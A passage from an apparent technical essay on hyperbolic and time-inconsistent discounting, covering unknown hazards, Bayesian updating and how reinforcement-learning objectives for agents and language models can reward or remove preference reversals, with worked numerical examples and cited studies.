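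| Hazard prior | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Uncertainty makes these agents more patient, especially over long delays, because a distant reward gets most of its value from the possibility that the hazard is very low. The exponential and hyperbolic functions belong to one family. If the prior is a gamma distribution with mean k, the weight is 1/(1 + kt/a)^a, where a larger a means a narrower prior. Setting a to 1 gives the hyperbola, and as a grows the curve approaches an exponential.

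### What the agent learns by surviving until Tuesday

Suppose that in the 16-or-30 example the agent does not mind waiting, but an unknown hazard may destroy the whole offer at any time. The agent's prior over the hazard rate is exponential with a mean of 1 per day. On Monday, it therefore expects the offer to last until Tuesday with probability 1/2 and until Wednesday with probability 1/3. It values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it plans to wait.

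If the offer is still there on Tuesday, the agent has learned something, because surviving the first day was more likely if the hazard was low. Bayes's rule tells it how to revise its beliefs. It multiplies the prior density of each rate by the probability of surviving so far at that rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After m days, the product is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + m)). This is another exponential distribution, with a mean of k/(1 + km) instead of k. Putting the new mean into the hyperbolic formula gives a reward t days further ahead the weight

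(1 + km)/(1 + k(m + t)).

With k = 1 and m = 1, the weights on Tuesday are 1 for Tuesday, 2/3 for Wednesday and 1/2 for Thursday. The 16 on Tuesday is worth 16 and the 30 on Wednesday is worth 20, so the agent waits.

The same thing happens with every prior. Given survival until Tuesday, the probability of surviving until Wednesday is its original value divided by the original probability of surviving until Tuesday. An agent that updates therefore divides all its original weights for the remaining dates by the same number, which Lattimore and Hutter showed time consistency requires. With the uniform prior in the table, for example, the agent compares 6.9 with 7.4 on Monday and 16 with 17.0 on Tuesday, and waits on both days.

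The agent reverses its choice only if it reuses Monday's weights on Tuesday. It then gives Wednesday's payment a weight of 1/2 instead of 2/3, so it values the 30 at 15 and takes the 16. A weight of 1/2 would be correct if the environment drew a new hazard rate independently each day, because the agent would then learn nothing about Tuesday's hazard from surviving Monday. But in that environment the chance of surviving two days is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, so on Monday the 30 would be worth 7.5 and the 16 would be worth 8. The agent would take the 16 on both days, which is impatient but consistent.

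| Hazard, and how the agent treats it | Monday's values of 16 and 30 | Tuesday's values of 16 and 30 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown but fixed, agent updates | 8 and 10 | 16 and 20 | waits on both days |
| Unknown but fixed, agent reuses Monday's weights | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 | reverses |
| New hazard each day | 8 and 7.5 | 16 and 15 | takes 16 on both days |
| Known to be 1 per day | 5.9 and 4.1 | 16 and 11.0 | takes 16 on both days |

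The reversing agent's Monday weights are right if the hazard lasts, but its Tuesday weights are right only if the hazard changes overnight. If the agent learns only that it has survived, no environment makes both sets of weights right. When the hazard lasts, taking the 16 has an expected value of 8 and waiting has an expected value of 10, so the agent loses a fifth of the expected value by reversing.

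Fedus and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning. They consider an environment that draws a hazard rate from the exponential prior once, at the start of each episode. Any policy's expected unweighted return in that environment equals its expected hyperbolically weighted return in the same environment without the hazard. The weights depend on time since the start of the episode, so they are date-based.

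Sozou wrote that he might appear inconsistent if he preferred wine in three months to cake in two months, but cake now to wine in a month. Readers later disputed whether this described an inconsistency. One objected that a person can hold both preferences today, and is inconsistent only if they actually switch to the cake when the two months are up. Another called this a quibble because Sozou was assuming that all else was equal, with no birthday or other reason to favour cake on a particular date. The reply added that people do treat promises of later rewards as less certain.

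Suppose the cake is worth 2, the wine is worth 3, and k is 1 per month. Today, a cake now is worth 2 and wine in a month is worth 1.5, while a cake in two months is worth 0.67 and wine in three months is worth 0.75. The person therefore prefers the cake in the first choice and the wine in the second, and both of these preferences follow from the unknown hazard, as the reply maintained. But after two months without a loss, the weight on a one-month delay has risen from 1/2 to 3/4, so the wine is worth 2.25 and the person still prefers it to the cake. All else is no longer equal, because two months of survival are evidence that the hazard is low.

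Dasgupta and Maskin rejected Sozou's model as an explanation of preference reversals for much the same reason, although they expected survival to make an agent more determined to keep to its plan. On both days in the example, waiting is worth exactly 1.25 times as much as taking the 16.

An apparent reversal can still be consistent if the agent learns more about one reward than about the other. Suppose the 16 and the 30 face independent hazards, each with the same exponential prior. On Tuesday, the agent can see whether the 16 has arrived but cannot check on the 30. If it had to commit on Monday, it would choose the 30, which has an expected value of 10, against 8 for the 16. If it can choose on Tuesday and the 16 has arrived, it takes the 16, because the 30 still has only a 1/3 chance of arriving. An experimenter who compared those two choices would record a reversal. Yet the agent followed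 its best plan from Monday, which was to take the 16 if it arrived and otherwise hold out for the 30. That plan has an expected value of 8 plus half of 10, or 13.

### Risk and pure time preference

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) separates the risk of losing a reward from the dislike of waiting for it. It revisits Strotz's problem, in which a person decides how to spread the consumption of a fixed stock, such as a cake, over time. In Halevy's version, the person may die or the rest of the cake may vanish at some unknown moment. The weight on future consumption is then the probability that the person will still be able to consume it, multiplied by pure time preference, which is the weight the person would give it if there were no risk.

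By Halevy's theorem, a person who updates by Bayes's rule and maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is time-consistent if and only if their pure time preference is exponential. This holds whether the risk of death is constant, rising, falling or unknown. As time passes, updating divides all the survival probabilities by the same number, so it cannot change how the person ranks their options. Pure time preference depends on delay, which is measured anew each day, so Strotz's theorem still applies to it.

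Updating therefore cannot make an agent consistent if its pure time preference is inconsistent. Suppose the agent in the 16-or-30 example faces the unknown hazard and also halves the value of anything it does not receive immediately. On Monday, it values the 16 at 4 and the 30 at 5, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, it correctly raises its estimate of survival to 2/3, but it now values the 30 at only 10 and takes the 16. If it instead discounts by 10 percent a day on top of the hazard, it compares 7.2 with 8.1 on Monday and 16 with 18 on Tuesday, so it prefers the 30 on both days.

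Halevy also proved that a time-consistent person has diminishing impatience if and only if the hazard rate they expect falls with time. His simplest example has two kinds of promises, those people keep and those they break. If one promise in five is the second kind and the person does not mind waiting, she prefers $100 today to a promise of $110 tomorrow, which is worth $88 to her. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $88 and $80. If the $100 is there after 30 days, she knows this promise is the kind people keep, so she values the $110 in full and waits another day.

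Death explains diminishing impatience less convincingly than broken promises do, because people's risk of dying rises with age after childhood. Halevy suggested that what people learn about their own frailty by surviving could outweigh the effect of ageing. In his model, each person has a fixed but unknown frailty, and their hazard rate is this frailty multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate b. Each year of survival is evidence of low frailty. With an exponential prior over frailty, the expected hazard falls over time if it starts above b.

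Actual mortality does not seem to meet this condition. In the hunter-gatherer estimates that Robson and Samuelson cite, annual mortality is higher at age sixty than at age ten, even though the figures for each age cover only people who reached it and so already reflect the early deaths of the frail. So mortality alone would not make someone with accurate beliefs less impatient about more distant delays. But people's beliefs may be inaccurate. Halevy cites surveys in which people estimated their chances of reaching a given age quite well but overestimated their chances of surviving from that age to a still older one. We would expect this if they saw survival as strong evidence of good health.

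### Uncertainty that survival does not resolve

Unknown hazards and unknown discount rates are mathematically similar, but an agent can learn about only the hazard by surviving. Halevy describes 1999 work in which Omar Azfar found that an agent with exponential pure time preference and an unknown constant hazard has diminishing impatience but makes consistent choices. Azfar also noted that choices become inconsistent if the agent instead doesn't know its own discount rate. Martin Weitzman later used a model with an unknown discount rate to argue that governments should apply lower discount rates to the more distant benefits of public projects.

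A committee of exponential discounters can be inconsistent if its members' shares of the vote stay fixed. Suppose that the members' discount rates have the same exponential distribution as the hazard rates above, with a mean of 1 per day. If the committee averages its members' discount factors, it gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t), so on Monday it votes to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it has the same members and uses the same average, so it takes the 16. An agent facing an unknown hazard would consider high rates less likely after surviving Monday night, but the committee's most impatient members still have their full vote. To stay consistent, the committee would have to scale each member's share of the vote on Tuesday by the discount factor that member applied on Monday to rewards due on Tuesday.

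Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic agent works much like this committee. A neural network estimates the value of each action under many values of γ, and the agent acts on a weighted average of the estimates. If those weights stay the same throughout an episode, the agent makes each decision as though the episode had just begun. It could imitate Bayesian updating by giving more weight to the estimates with a high γ as the episode went on.

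### Doubt and certainty in people's choices

If an unknown hazard explains why people discount hyperbolically, the probability they assign to receiving a reward should fall hyperbolically with its delay. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested this on 31 students in Tokyo. The students made hypothetical choices between smaller amounts at once and 1,000 yen after a delay of one week to 25 years. They then said how sure they were, in percent, that they would get the delayed money.

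A hyperbola fitted the stated probabilities better than an exponential did, and students whose confidence fell faster with delay tended to discount more steeply. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) cites the hyperbolic decline as support for Sozou's theory. Takahashi and colleagues were more cautious. They also estimated how strongly each student disliked the uncertainty that came with delay, found no significant correlation between this and the student's discounting, and concluded that this dislike did not account for the discounting. Neither result is strong, because the sample was small and the students stated their probabilities just after making their choices, so the choices may have influenced their answers.

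Doubt about future payments can also lead an experimenter to mistake exponential discounters for hyperbolic ones. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) show that when people do not fully believe they will be paid, their effective discount rate declines with the waiting time. Hyperbolic pure time preference would persist even if people were certain they would be paid, so making the payments more credible should help to distinguish it from doubt.

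Uncertainty about survival can cause genuine reversals if an agent gives special weight to certainty. Suppose the agent in the 16-or-30 example knows that it has a 90 percent chance of surviving each day. It values certain rewards in full, but values uncertain ones at half their size times their probability. On Monday, both rewards are uncertain and are worth 7.2 and 12.15, so the agent prefers the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is certain and worth 16, while the 30 is still uncertain and worth 13.5, so the agent takes the 16. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gave the same values with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, but this agent has no pure time preference. Updating does not prevent the reversal, because the agent already knows the hazard. Halevy's theorem does not rule it out either, because the agent does not maximise expected utility.

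People's choices suggest that certainty does have this kind of appeal. In an experiment that Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma published in 1995, 82 percent of one group preferred 100 guilders now to 110 guilders in four weeks. When both payments were 26 weeks further off, only 37 percent of another group chose the 100. The difference almost disappeared when two more groups faced the same choices with only a 50 percent chance of being paid, as 39 percent chose the 100 in the near choice and 33 percent in the distant one.

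An unknown hazard cannot explain this if people maximise expected utility. Halving the probability of both payments halves the value of each, so their ranking stays the same. At least part of people's diminishing impatience therefore seems to come from the appeal of certainty, which can make them reverse their choices when a reward becomes certain. But each group chose only once, so the experiment did not show anyone changing their mind.

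### What a consistent agent has to remember

An agent that faces an unknown but fixed hazard can stay consistent with very little memory. If survival is its only evidence, it can calculate its current weights from its prior and the elapsed time. If the hazard is known, or changes independently every day, the agent does not even need to track time, because its weights are exponential and never have to change. But if the hazard is unknown and fixed, an agent without a clock or any record of the past cannot tell whether it has survived for one day or a hundred, so it cannot make the correction a hyperbolic discounter needs to keep to its plan.

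## What does gradient-based training reward in choices over time?

Gradient-based training usually rewards consistent choices, because most developers use objectives under which the same plan is best at every step. Other objectives reward an agent for reversing its choice, depending on how they credit each action. With the same hyperbolic weights, waiting for the reward of 30 scores higher than taking the reward of 16 if the objective counts delays from the start of the episode, but lower if it counts them from the action. Training an agent to copy people also teaches it any reversals they show.

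### What carries over from evolution

Evolution and gradient-based training both act on behaviour, and both have more effect on mistakes that are frequent and large. In the 16-or-30 example, let p be the probability that the policy waits on Tuesday, and suppose a single parameter θ sets it through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the offer comes up in a fraction f of episodes, the expected return rises with θ at the rate 14 × f × p(1 − p), where 14 is the reward lost by taking the 16 instead of waiting for the 30. If the choice never arises, it has no effect on θ, although in a large network, training on other choices may still change this one.

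The factor p(1 − p) corresponds to heritable variation. It is about 0.25 when the policy waits half the time and about 0.01 when it waits once in a hundred episodes, so the policy that rarely waits learns to wait roughly 25 times more slowly. If a policy never waits, training cannot reinforce waiting.

Training and evolution differ most in how they score behaviour. Survival and population growth determine how much a later birth counts for an animal, whereas a developer can choose the discount function used in training, such as γ = 1, γ = 0.5 or a hyperbola. Evolution also scores each animal by a single total, its number of descendants, so of two conflicting plans the one with the higher total wins. Training adjusts one policy in small steps and can score each action separately, so the scores for Monday's actions can favour a different plan from the scores for Tuesday's.

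### Four ways to credit the same choices

Suppose both rewards are certain to arrive. The agent makes a binding choice on Monday in half the episodes and on Tuesday in the other half. Training makes an action more likely when its credit, the weighted sum of the rewards that follow it, is higher than the alternative's.

| Objective | Monday's credit for the 16 and the 30 | Tuesday's credit for the 16 and the 30 | What training favours |
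|---|---|---|---|
| Plain return | 16 and 30 | 16 and 30 | the 30 on both days |
| Hyperbolic, date-based | 8 and 10 | 8 and 10 | the 30 on both days |
| Hyperbolic, delay-based | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 | the 30 on Monday, the 16 on Tuesday |
| Imitation of people | depends on what people chose | depends on what people chose | people's choices on each day |

Under the plain return, a policy that always waits averages 30 per episode, while one that reverses averages 23. A policy that always takes the 16 is also consistent, but it averages only 16. Training penalises each choice of the 16 and has no separate penalty for inconsistency. The agent becomes consistent because waiting is the best choice on both days.

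Exponential weights can also remove the reversal in favor of the 16. With γ = 0.5, the 16 gets more credit on both days, so training teaches the agent to take it on Monday too.

The committed plan still scores highest under hyperbolic date-based weights. The waiting policy averages 10 and the reversing policy 9. Waiting now leads by 2 instead of 14, so learning may be slower, but it still favors waiting.

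The plain return, exponential weights and date-based weights all meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency, but hyperbolic weights that restart at every action do not.

### Consistent plans that need a clock

An objective can be consistent and still require the agent to treat the same offer differently on different days. Suppose each day's weight is the average of two exponentials, one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.1, both counted from Monday. The weights for Monday to Wednesday are then 1, 0.5 and 0.41. If the agent can have 16 on Monday or 30 on Tuesday, these are worth 16 and 15, so it should take the 16. If the same offer comes a day later, 16 on Tuesday is worth 8 and 30 on Wednesday is worth 12.3, so it should wait for the 30.

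On Monday the agent already prefers to wait if the second offer comes, and on Tuesday it waits, so this is not a preference reversal. But a policy without a clock must treat both offers alike, so its best choice is to wait both times, which loses 1 on the first offer.

Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, studied returns that add up several streams of rewards, each with its own discount factor. They proved that even in a small environment, every policy that ignores the date, including those that choose at random, can fall short of the best achievable return by more than some fixed amount. The best policy depends on the date, but with finitely many states and actions, there is one that stops changing after some point. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, explains that the stream with the highest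 discount factor loses value most slowly, so it eventually outweighs the others, which then matter only for breaking ties.

The remedy is to include the date in what the policy observes. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz describe how this turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor. The same reward then varies in size with the date, and standard methods apply.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) presents a learning method for non-exponential discount functions, including hyperbolas, when a model of the environment is available. The method uses a neural network that takes the state and the time as inputs. At time t, the weight on a reward at a later time τ is S(τ)/S(t), where S(t) is the probability of surviving until time t. Dividing by S(t) in this way also keeps an agent consistent when it faces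 an unknown hazard. The paper uses steeper versions of the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), because the plain version gives an endless stream of steady rewards an infinite value.

They tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, an agent could spend its income for immediate reward or invest it to earn interest. With hyperbolic weights, it learned to spend at first and invest later. In the other, a point could move along a line towards a small reward nearby on one side or a large one farther away on the other. In a sample run, it went to the small reward, stayed there for a while and then moved towards the large one. With exponential weights, the learned policies did not change with time.

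Schultheis and colleagues call these switches preference reversals, but the agents switch from the sooner reward to the later one, the opposite of the usual human pattern. The plan that was best at the start already includes the switch. The agents grow more patient the longer they survive, like any agent that updates its estimate of an unknown hazard.

### How delay-based credit installs a reversal

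When the discount weights restart at each action, training assigns a credit of 16 to taking the 16 on Tuesday and only 15 to waiting for the 30. Each Tuesday episode therefore makes the policy slightly more likely to take the 16, while each Monday episode makes it more likely to lock in the 30. Training produces this reversal, so further training will not remove it.

To learn a different choice for each day, the policy has to tell the two situations apart. If a single parameter sets the probability of choosing the 30 on both days, the advantage of 2 for waiting on Monday outweighs the advantage of 1 for taking the 16 on Tuesday, and the policy learns to wait on both days. It would learn to take the 16 on both days if Tuesday's choice came up more than twice as often as Monday's.

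The analysis is more complicated when Monday's action affects the choice the agent faces on Tuesday. Suppose that on Monday the agent can either lock in 27 on Wednesday or leave the choice between the 16 and the 30 open until Tuesday. Locking in is worth 27 × 1/3, or 9. Leaving the choice open is worth 8 if the agent then takes the 16 and 10 if it waits, so if it waits with probability p, the average is 8 + 2p.

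An on-policy learner trains on episodes generated by its current policy, so the credit for Monday's choice depends on how the policy currently acts on Tuesday. Suppose p, the probability of waiting on Tuesday, starts at 0.9. Leaving the choice open on Monday is then worth 9.8, compared with 9 for locking in the 27, so training moves Monday's policy towards leaving it open. Meanwhile, training on Tuesday's choices keeps lowering p. Once p falls below one half, leaving the choice open is worth less than 9, and Monday's policy starts to move towards locking in the 27. By the end of training, the agent nearly always locks it in. Tuesday's policy keeps drifting towards taking the 16, but more and more slowly, because the agent rarely reaches Tuesday with the choice still open.

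The trained agent gives up some reward to commit itself in advance, as a sophisticated agent would, but it doesn't have to predict its own behaviour to do this. The pigeons that learned to peck the third key may have learned to do so in much the same way.

The result is an equilibrium between the agent's successive selves, meaning the same policy choosing at different times. Monday's self does best by locking in the 27, because Tuesday's self would do best by taking the 16 if the choice were left open. Neither gains by changing its choice alone. Leaving the choice open on Monday and then waiting on Tuesday would bring in 30 instead of 27, and would be worth 10 instead of 9 by Monday's weights. Training cannot reach that plan because Tuesday's self would have to choose an action that gets less credit.

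Lattimore and Hutter analyse an inconsistent agent as a game with one player for each time step. They prove that, under mild conditions, the game has at least one equilibrium, where every player's action is best given what later players will do. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) looks for the same kind of solution in continuous time. *Being serious about non-commitment* compares the setting to perfect competition, in which no single participant is large enough to affect prices.

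The game between an agent's successive selves may have several equilibria. Lattimore and Hutter return to their agent that looks only one step ahead and, if naive, waits forever. It can collect a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. In one equilibrium its policy is to collect at odd-numbered steps, and in the other it is to collect at even-numbered steps. If its later selves would collect at odd-numbered steps, the first self should take the 1/2, because the next chance anyone would take is at the third step, to which the first self gives no weight. If they would collect at even-numbered steps, it should wait for the 2/3.

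A gradient learner might reach either policy, depending on its starting parameters. In a task with a last step, the later choices can settle first and the earlier ones then adjust to them. An endless task has no last choice to settle first, and training may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that an equilibrium policy is sometimes not the best policy under any single list of weights. We therefore cannot always describe an agent trained this way as maximising a discounted sum, however unusual the discount function.

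### The factor that most programs leave out

Many reinforcement learning programs already measure delay from each new action. With exponential discounting, this does not cause preference reversals, but it has other effects.

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly. For an exponentially discounted return, the correct update for an action at step t is the product of three terms: the change in the parameters that would make the action more likely, the action's credit with delays counted from step t, and γ^t, which converts that credit into its value at the start of the episode. Most implementations leave out γ^t.

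In the example with γ = 0.9, the correct credits on Tuesday are 14.4 for the 16 and 24.3 for the 30. Without γ^t they are 16 and 27. Waiting earns more credit either way, because leaving out the factor divides both credits by 0.9. Hyperbolic discounting has no such common factor. If a programmer takes standard code and replaces γ^t with 1/(1 + t) in the credit for each action, Tuesday's credits become 16 and 15 instead of 8 and 10. This turns a consistent date-based objective into a delay-based one that teaches the agent to reverse its choice.

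*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that, for any γ below 1, the usual policy gradient update, which omits γ^t, need not be the gradient of any function. In the paper's example, an agent makes two choices in a row, each controlled by a separate parameter, and receives a reward of 1 only if both are correct.

If the update were a gradient, each parameter would influence the other's update equally. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent chooses correctly half the time at each step. Raising the second parameter increases the first one's update at a rate of 0.9/16, while raising the first increases the second one's update at a rate of 1/16. The rates differ because the update discounts the reward by one step for the first choice but not at all for the second, as if the episode had just begun. With γ = 1, the rates are equal and the usual update is the gradient of the undiscounted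 return.

The usual update can even lead to the worst possible policy. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, γ is 0, so training credits each action only with its immediate reward. At the first step, the good action brings 1 and the bad action −1. At the second, the good action brings −2 followed by 100, and the bad action brings 2 followed by −100. One parameter controls every choice, so the agent cannot act differently at the two steps. The good action's immediate reward is higher by 2 at the first step, but the bad action's is higher by 4 at the second, so training settles on the bad action throughout. The agent's total reward is then −99 instead of 99. Its discounted return, which here counts only the first reward, is also worse, at −1 instead of 1. The correct update would have ignored the second step, because γ^t is 0 there.

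The example is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say similar ones exist with γ at 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) also traces the fault to the usual update, which does not properly account for how changing the policy changes the states the agent later visits.

Nota and Thomas found that all eight of the popular algorithms they examined leave out the factor, and that only one of the eight papers introducing these algorithms points this out. Their theorem does not cover every feature of the algorithms, and they acknowledge that it is unclear why the methods work well in practice. One reason may be that γ is usually close to 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return and shows that the approximation error is at most proportional to 1 − γ.

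### Learning from people's choices

A developer can also train an agent to predict what people would say or do. The objective, called the loss, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, whether or not the people chose well.

Suppose a model learns to predict the answers in Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, where 82 percent chose the 100 guilders when it was immediate and 37 percent when it was 26 weeks away. Its loss on each answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. A model that gives the same probability for both choices does best at 59.5 percent, with an average loss of about 0.67. A model that gives 82 percent for the near choice and 37 percent for the distant one has an average loss of about 0.57, so training favours the second model.

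The model has copied only diminishing impatience, but this may lead to a genuine preference reversal. If the model gives the same answer to the same question whenever it is asked, its preferences are time-invariant. So after 26 weeks, when the distant choice has become the near one, the model switches to favouring the 100.

The people a model learned from might have kept to their plans, like the time-consistent students in Halevy's experiment whose preferences were not stationary. If the model copied the answers those students gave in one sitting, then gave the same answers about the same delays at every later date, it would be less consistent than they were. Including the date and the original plan in the model's input could prevent this, but only if the training data show people using that information to keep to their plans.

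A model could learn reversals directly from data that follow people over time. If people often resolve to save and then spend the money, a model that predicts spending has a lower loss than one that predicts saving. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* that most studies of hyperbolic discounting in people concern single decisions, so they offer little evidence on how often people abandon their plans.

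A developer who wants an agent to learn what people value without copying their lapses has to separate people's rewards from their discounting. Moore and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that people discount exponentially. Under that assumption, someone who drops a savings plan seems to have changed their mind about what is valuable. Schultheis and colleagues' method can also infer a person's discount function from when they switch from one action to another. In simulations, the estimates mostly moved towards the correct parameters, but the method assumes that the rewards are known, which they seldom are outside an experiment.

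### How developers train language models

Language models first learn by imitation, predicting text that people wrote. The reinforcement learning that follows mostly uses the plain return. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, and developers rarely try other values. Many also give a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer. With γ = 1, every step then gets the same credit, however long the answer is.

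Developers often train multi-turn agents the same way. *EPO* (2025) describes agents that receive a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of a task, with no discounting (γ = 1) and the same final reward assigned to every turn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that many methods reward only the whole run. Such an objective does not reward abandoning a plan halfway if finishing it would bring a better result.

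*TRACE* (2026) points out that a single final reward does not show which turns helped, so some methods divide the reward into credit for individual steps. If these credits always add up to the final reward and γ is 1, the plain return is unchanged. If they do not add up, the developer has written a different objective and has to check it separately.

Another setting, λ, can look like a discount factor. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy gradient method, often runs with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. After each token (a word or part of a word), PPO estimates how well the answer is going. It credits the token with later changes in this estimate, multiplying a change l tokens later by λ^l. If the estimates are accurate, a good token raises the estimate at once and λ makes no difference on average. If the estimates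 were all zero, the credit for a final reward 100 tokens away would shrink to 0.6 percent of that reward. The weights would still be exponential, so they would make the model impatient but not time-inconsistent.

#### Discounting to save words and turns

Some developers use a γ below 1 to make models more concise. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies discounting to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that compares several answers to the same question. On a set of school mathematics problems, discounting shortened one model's answers by 22 percent and another's by 13 percent, with no significant change in accuracy. For each model, the researchers reported the setting with the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training, so these figures are favourable.

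In *GEM* (2025), a model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. Lower values of the discount factor γ led it to use fewer turns, approaching the number that binary search needs. Impatience helped in this task because extra guesses were wasteful.

Impatience can also make a model less accurate. *ProCredit* (2026) describes a "length tax" on agents that work over many turns. With γ = 0.95, an extra turn that changes nothing else reduces the discounted value of every later reward by 5 percent. The trained models used fewer turns but lost accuracy, mostly on medium and hard tasks. All of these objectives discount exponentially, so by themselves they don't reward a model for reversing its preferences as rewards get closer.

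#### Two discount factors at once

ProCredit combines undiscounted credit for the whole run with credit for each turn, which it may discount. Even if two objectives are each time-consistent, their sum can be time-inconsistent when training recombines them at every turn with the same weights.

Suppose the two kinds of credit count equally and γ is 0.95, so that a reward d turns away has the weight (1 + 0.95^d)/2. An agent chooses between a reward of 30 and a smaller one that comes 20 turns earlier. If it chooses 20 turns before the smaller reward is due, it prefers the 30 as long as the smaller reward is below 24.9. If it chooses when the smaller reward is available immediately, it prefers the 30 only if the smaller reward is below 20.4. For amounts between 20.4 and 24.9, it therefore prefers the 30 in advance but switches to the smaller reward once that is available. If the two rewards are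 one turn apart and the agent chooses either one turn ahead or when the smaller reward is available, it reverses only for amounts between 29.25 and 29.27. This calculation leaves out how the actual method rescales each kind of credit, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not that ProCredit's models reverse.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) comes closest to the delay-based objective. It trains models with a separate discount factor for each type of reward, counted from each token. A low factor worked best for a repetition penalty, because it singled out the tokens at fault, and a higher one for correct answers. When the researchers lowered the factor for correct answers, the models quickly dropped any approach that did not seem to lead immediately to a solution.

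An agent that discounts different types of reward at different rates can reverse its preferences, even if it discounts each type exponentially. Suppose one type has a daily discount factor of γ = 0.5 and another has γ = 1. On Monday, 40 of the first type due on Tuesday is worth 20, so the agent prefers 30 of the second type due on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the first reward is worth the full 40, so the agent takes it instead. Feinberg and Shwartz's criterion also uses a separate factor for each reward stream, but it discounts from the start, so the 40 would still be worth 20 on Tuesday and the agent would not switch. The repetition penalty may never conflict with correctness in this way, and abandoning an approach early is not in itself a preference reversal.

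#### Human ratings and the pull of the original model

Developers also train language models on human ratings. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which response they prefer, and developers then train the language model to raise its predicted rating. This combines imitation with maximizing the plain return. If raters approve of a plan to save when they read it on Monday, but on Tuesday prefer a response that recommends spending, the reward contains their reversal. Setting γ to 1 does not remove the reversal, because it comes from the ratings rather than from discounting. Raters may not behave like this, but if they did, training would reproduce the reversal in the model.

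Reinforcement learning may also preserve some of what the model learned from human text. According to TRACE, a common objective subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. The penalty is a constant c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the 16-or-30 example, the best policy under this objective multiplies the original odds of waiting by e^(14/c).

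Suppose imitation has produced a model that waits only 20 percent of the time on Tuesday. With c = 2, the best policy waits more than 99 percent of the time, so the reward nearly eliminates the habit of not waiting. With c = 14, the best policy waits only 40 percent of the time, so the habit would persist even after unlimited training on this exact choice.

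## Which environments select against inconsistency, and which select for it?

An environment selects against time-inconsistent choices when an agent that abandons its plan gets less of the reward it is trained on. For this to happen, the agent must face real choices between sooner and later rewards and sometimes try waiting, episodes must include both the plan and its outcome, and the policy must be able to tell how much time has passed. A policy that can't tell may do best by reversing its choice, even when the objective is consistent. Traders, selection across episodes and forecasting errors add other pressures.

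### What an environment needs to penalise reversals

Training can select for or against time-inconsistent discounting only if the agent sometimes has to choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Fedus and colleagues point out that if the same path is best in both the short and the long run, every discount function leads to the same policy.

Even real trade-offs often fail to expose a reversal. Suppose the agent must choose between the 30 on Wednesday and a Tuesday payment drawn at random between 0 and 30. An agent with delay-based hyperbolic weights and k = 1 reverses only when the Tuesday payment is between 15 and 20, which is one offer in six. Taking any Tuesday payment below 30 lowers the plain return, so a network might learn from the other offers to wait and then do the same in this range, but that isn't guaranteed.

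The plan and its outcome must also fall within one graded episode. Suppose a developer treats Monday and Tuesday as separate episodes. On Monday, a human rater gives higher marks to a plan to wait. On Tuesday, the agent earns 16 if it takes the smaller reward and nothing if it waits, because the 30 arrives after the episode ends. Training then teaches the agent to plan to wait and then take the 16, although neither score involves a discount function. If one episode runs from Monday to Wednesday and only the rewards count, waiting earns 30 and the conflict disappears.

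A time limit can cause similar trouble when the agent cannot see how much time remains. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that such an agent experiences the limit as a random chance of the episode ending. Suppose every episode ends on Wednesday night, and the agent is equally likely to meet the offer "16 now or 30 tomorrow" on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. An agent that knows the date waits on the first two days, takes the 16 on Wednesday and averages 25.3. An agent that doesn't know the date averages 20 if it always waits and 16 if it never does. The paper's remedy is to include the remaining time in the agent's observations.

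Training can reinforce waiting only if the policy sometimes waits long enough to get the larger reward, which happens less often when the agent has to turn down the smaller reward repeatedly. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 16 at any of ten steps before a reward of 30 arrives, and it initially waits half the time at each step. It then reaches the 30 in about one episode in a thousand. At the first step, waiting is worth only 0.03 more on average than taking the 16, and random variation between episodes can easily hide this difference.

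### When a missing clock makes reversal the best policy

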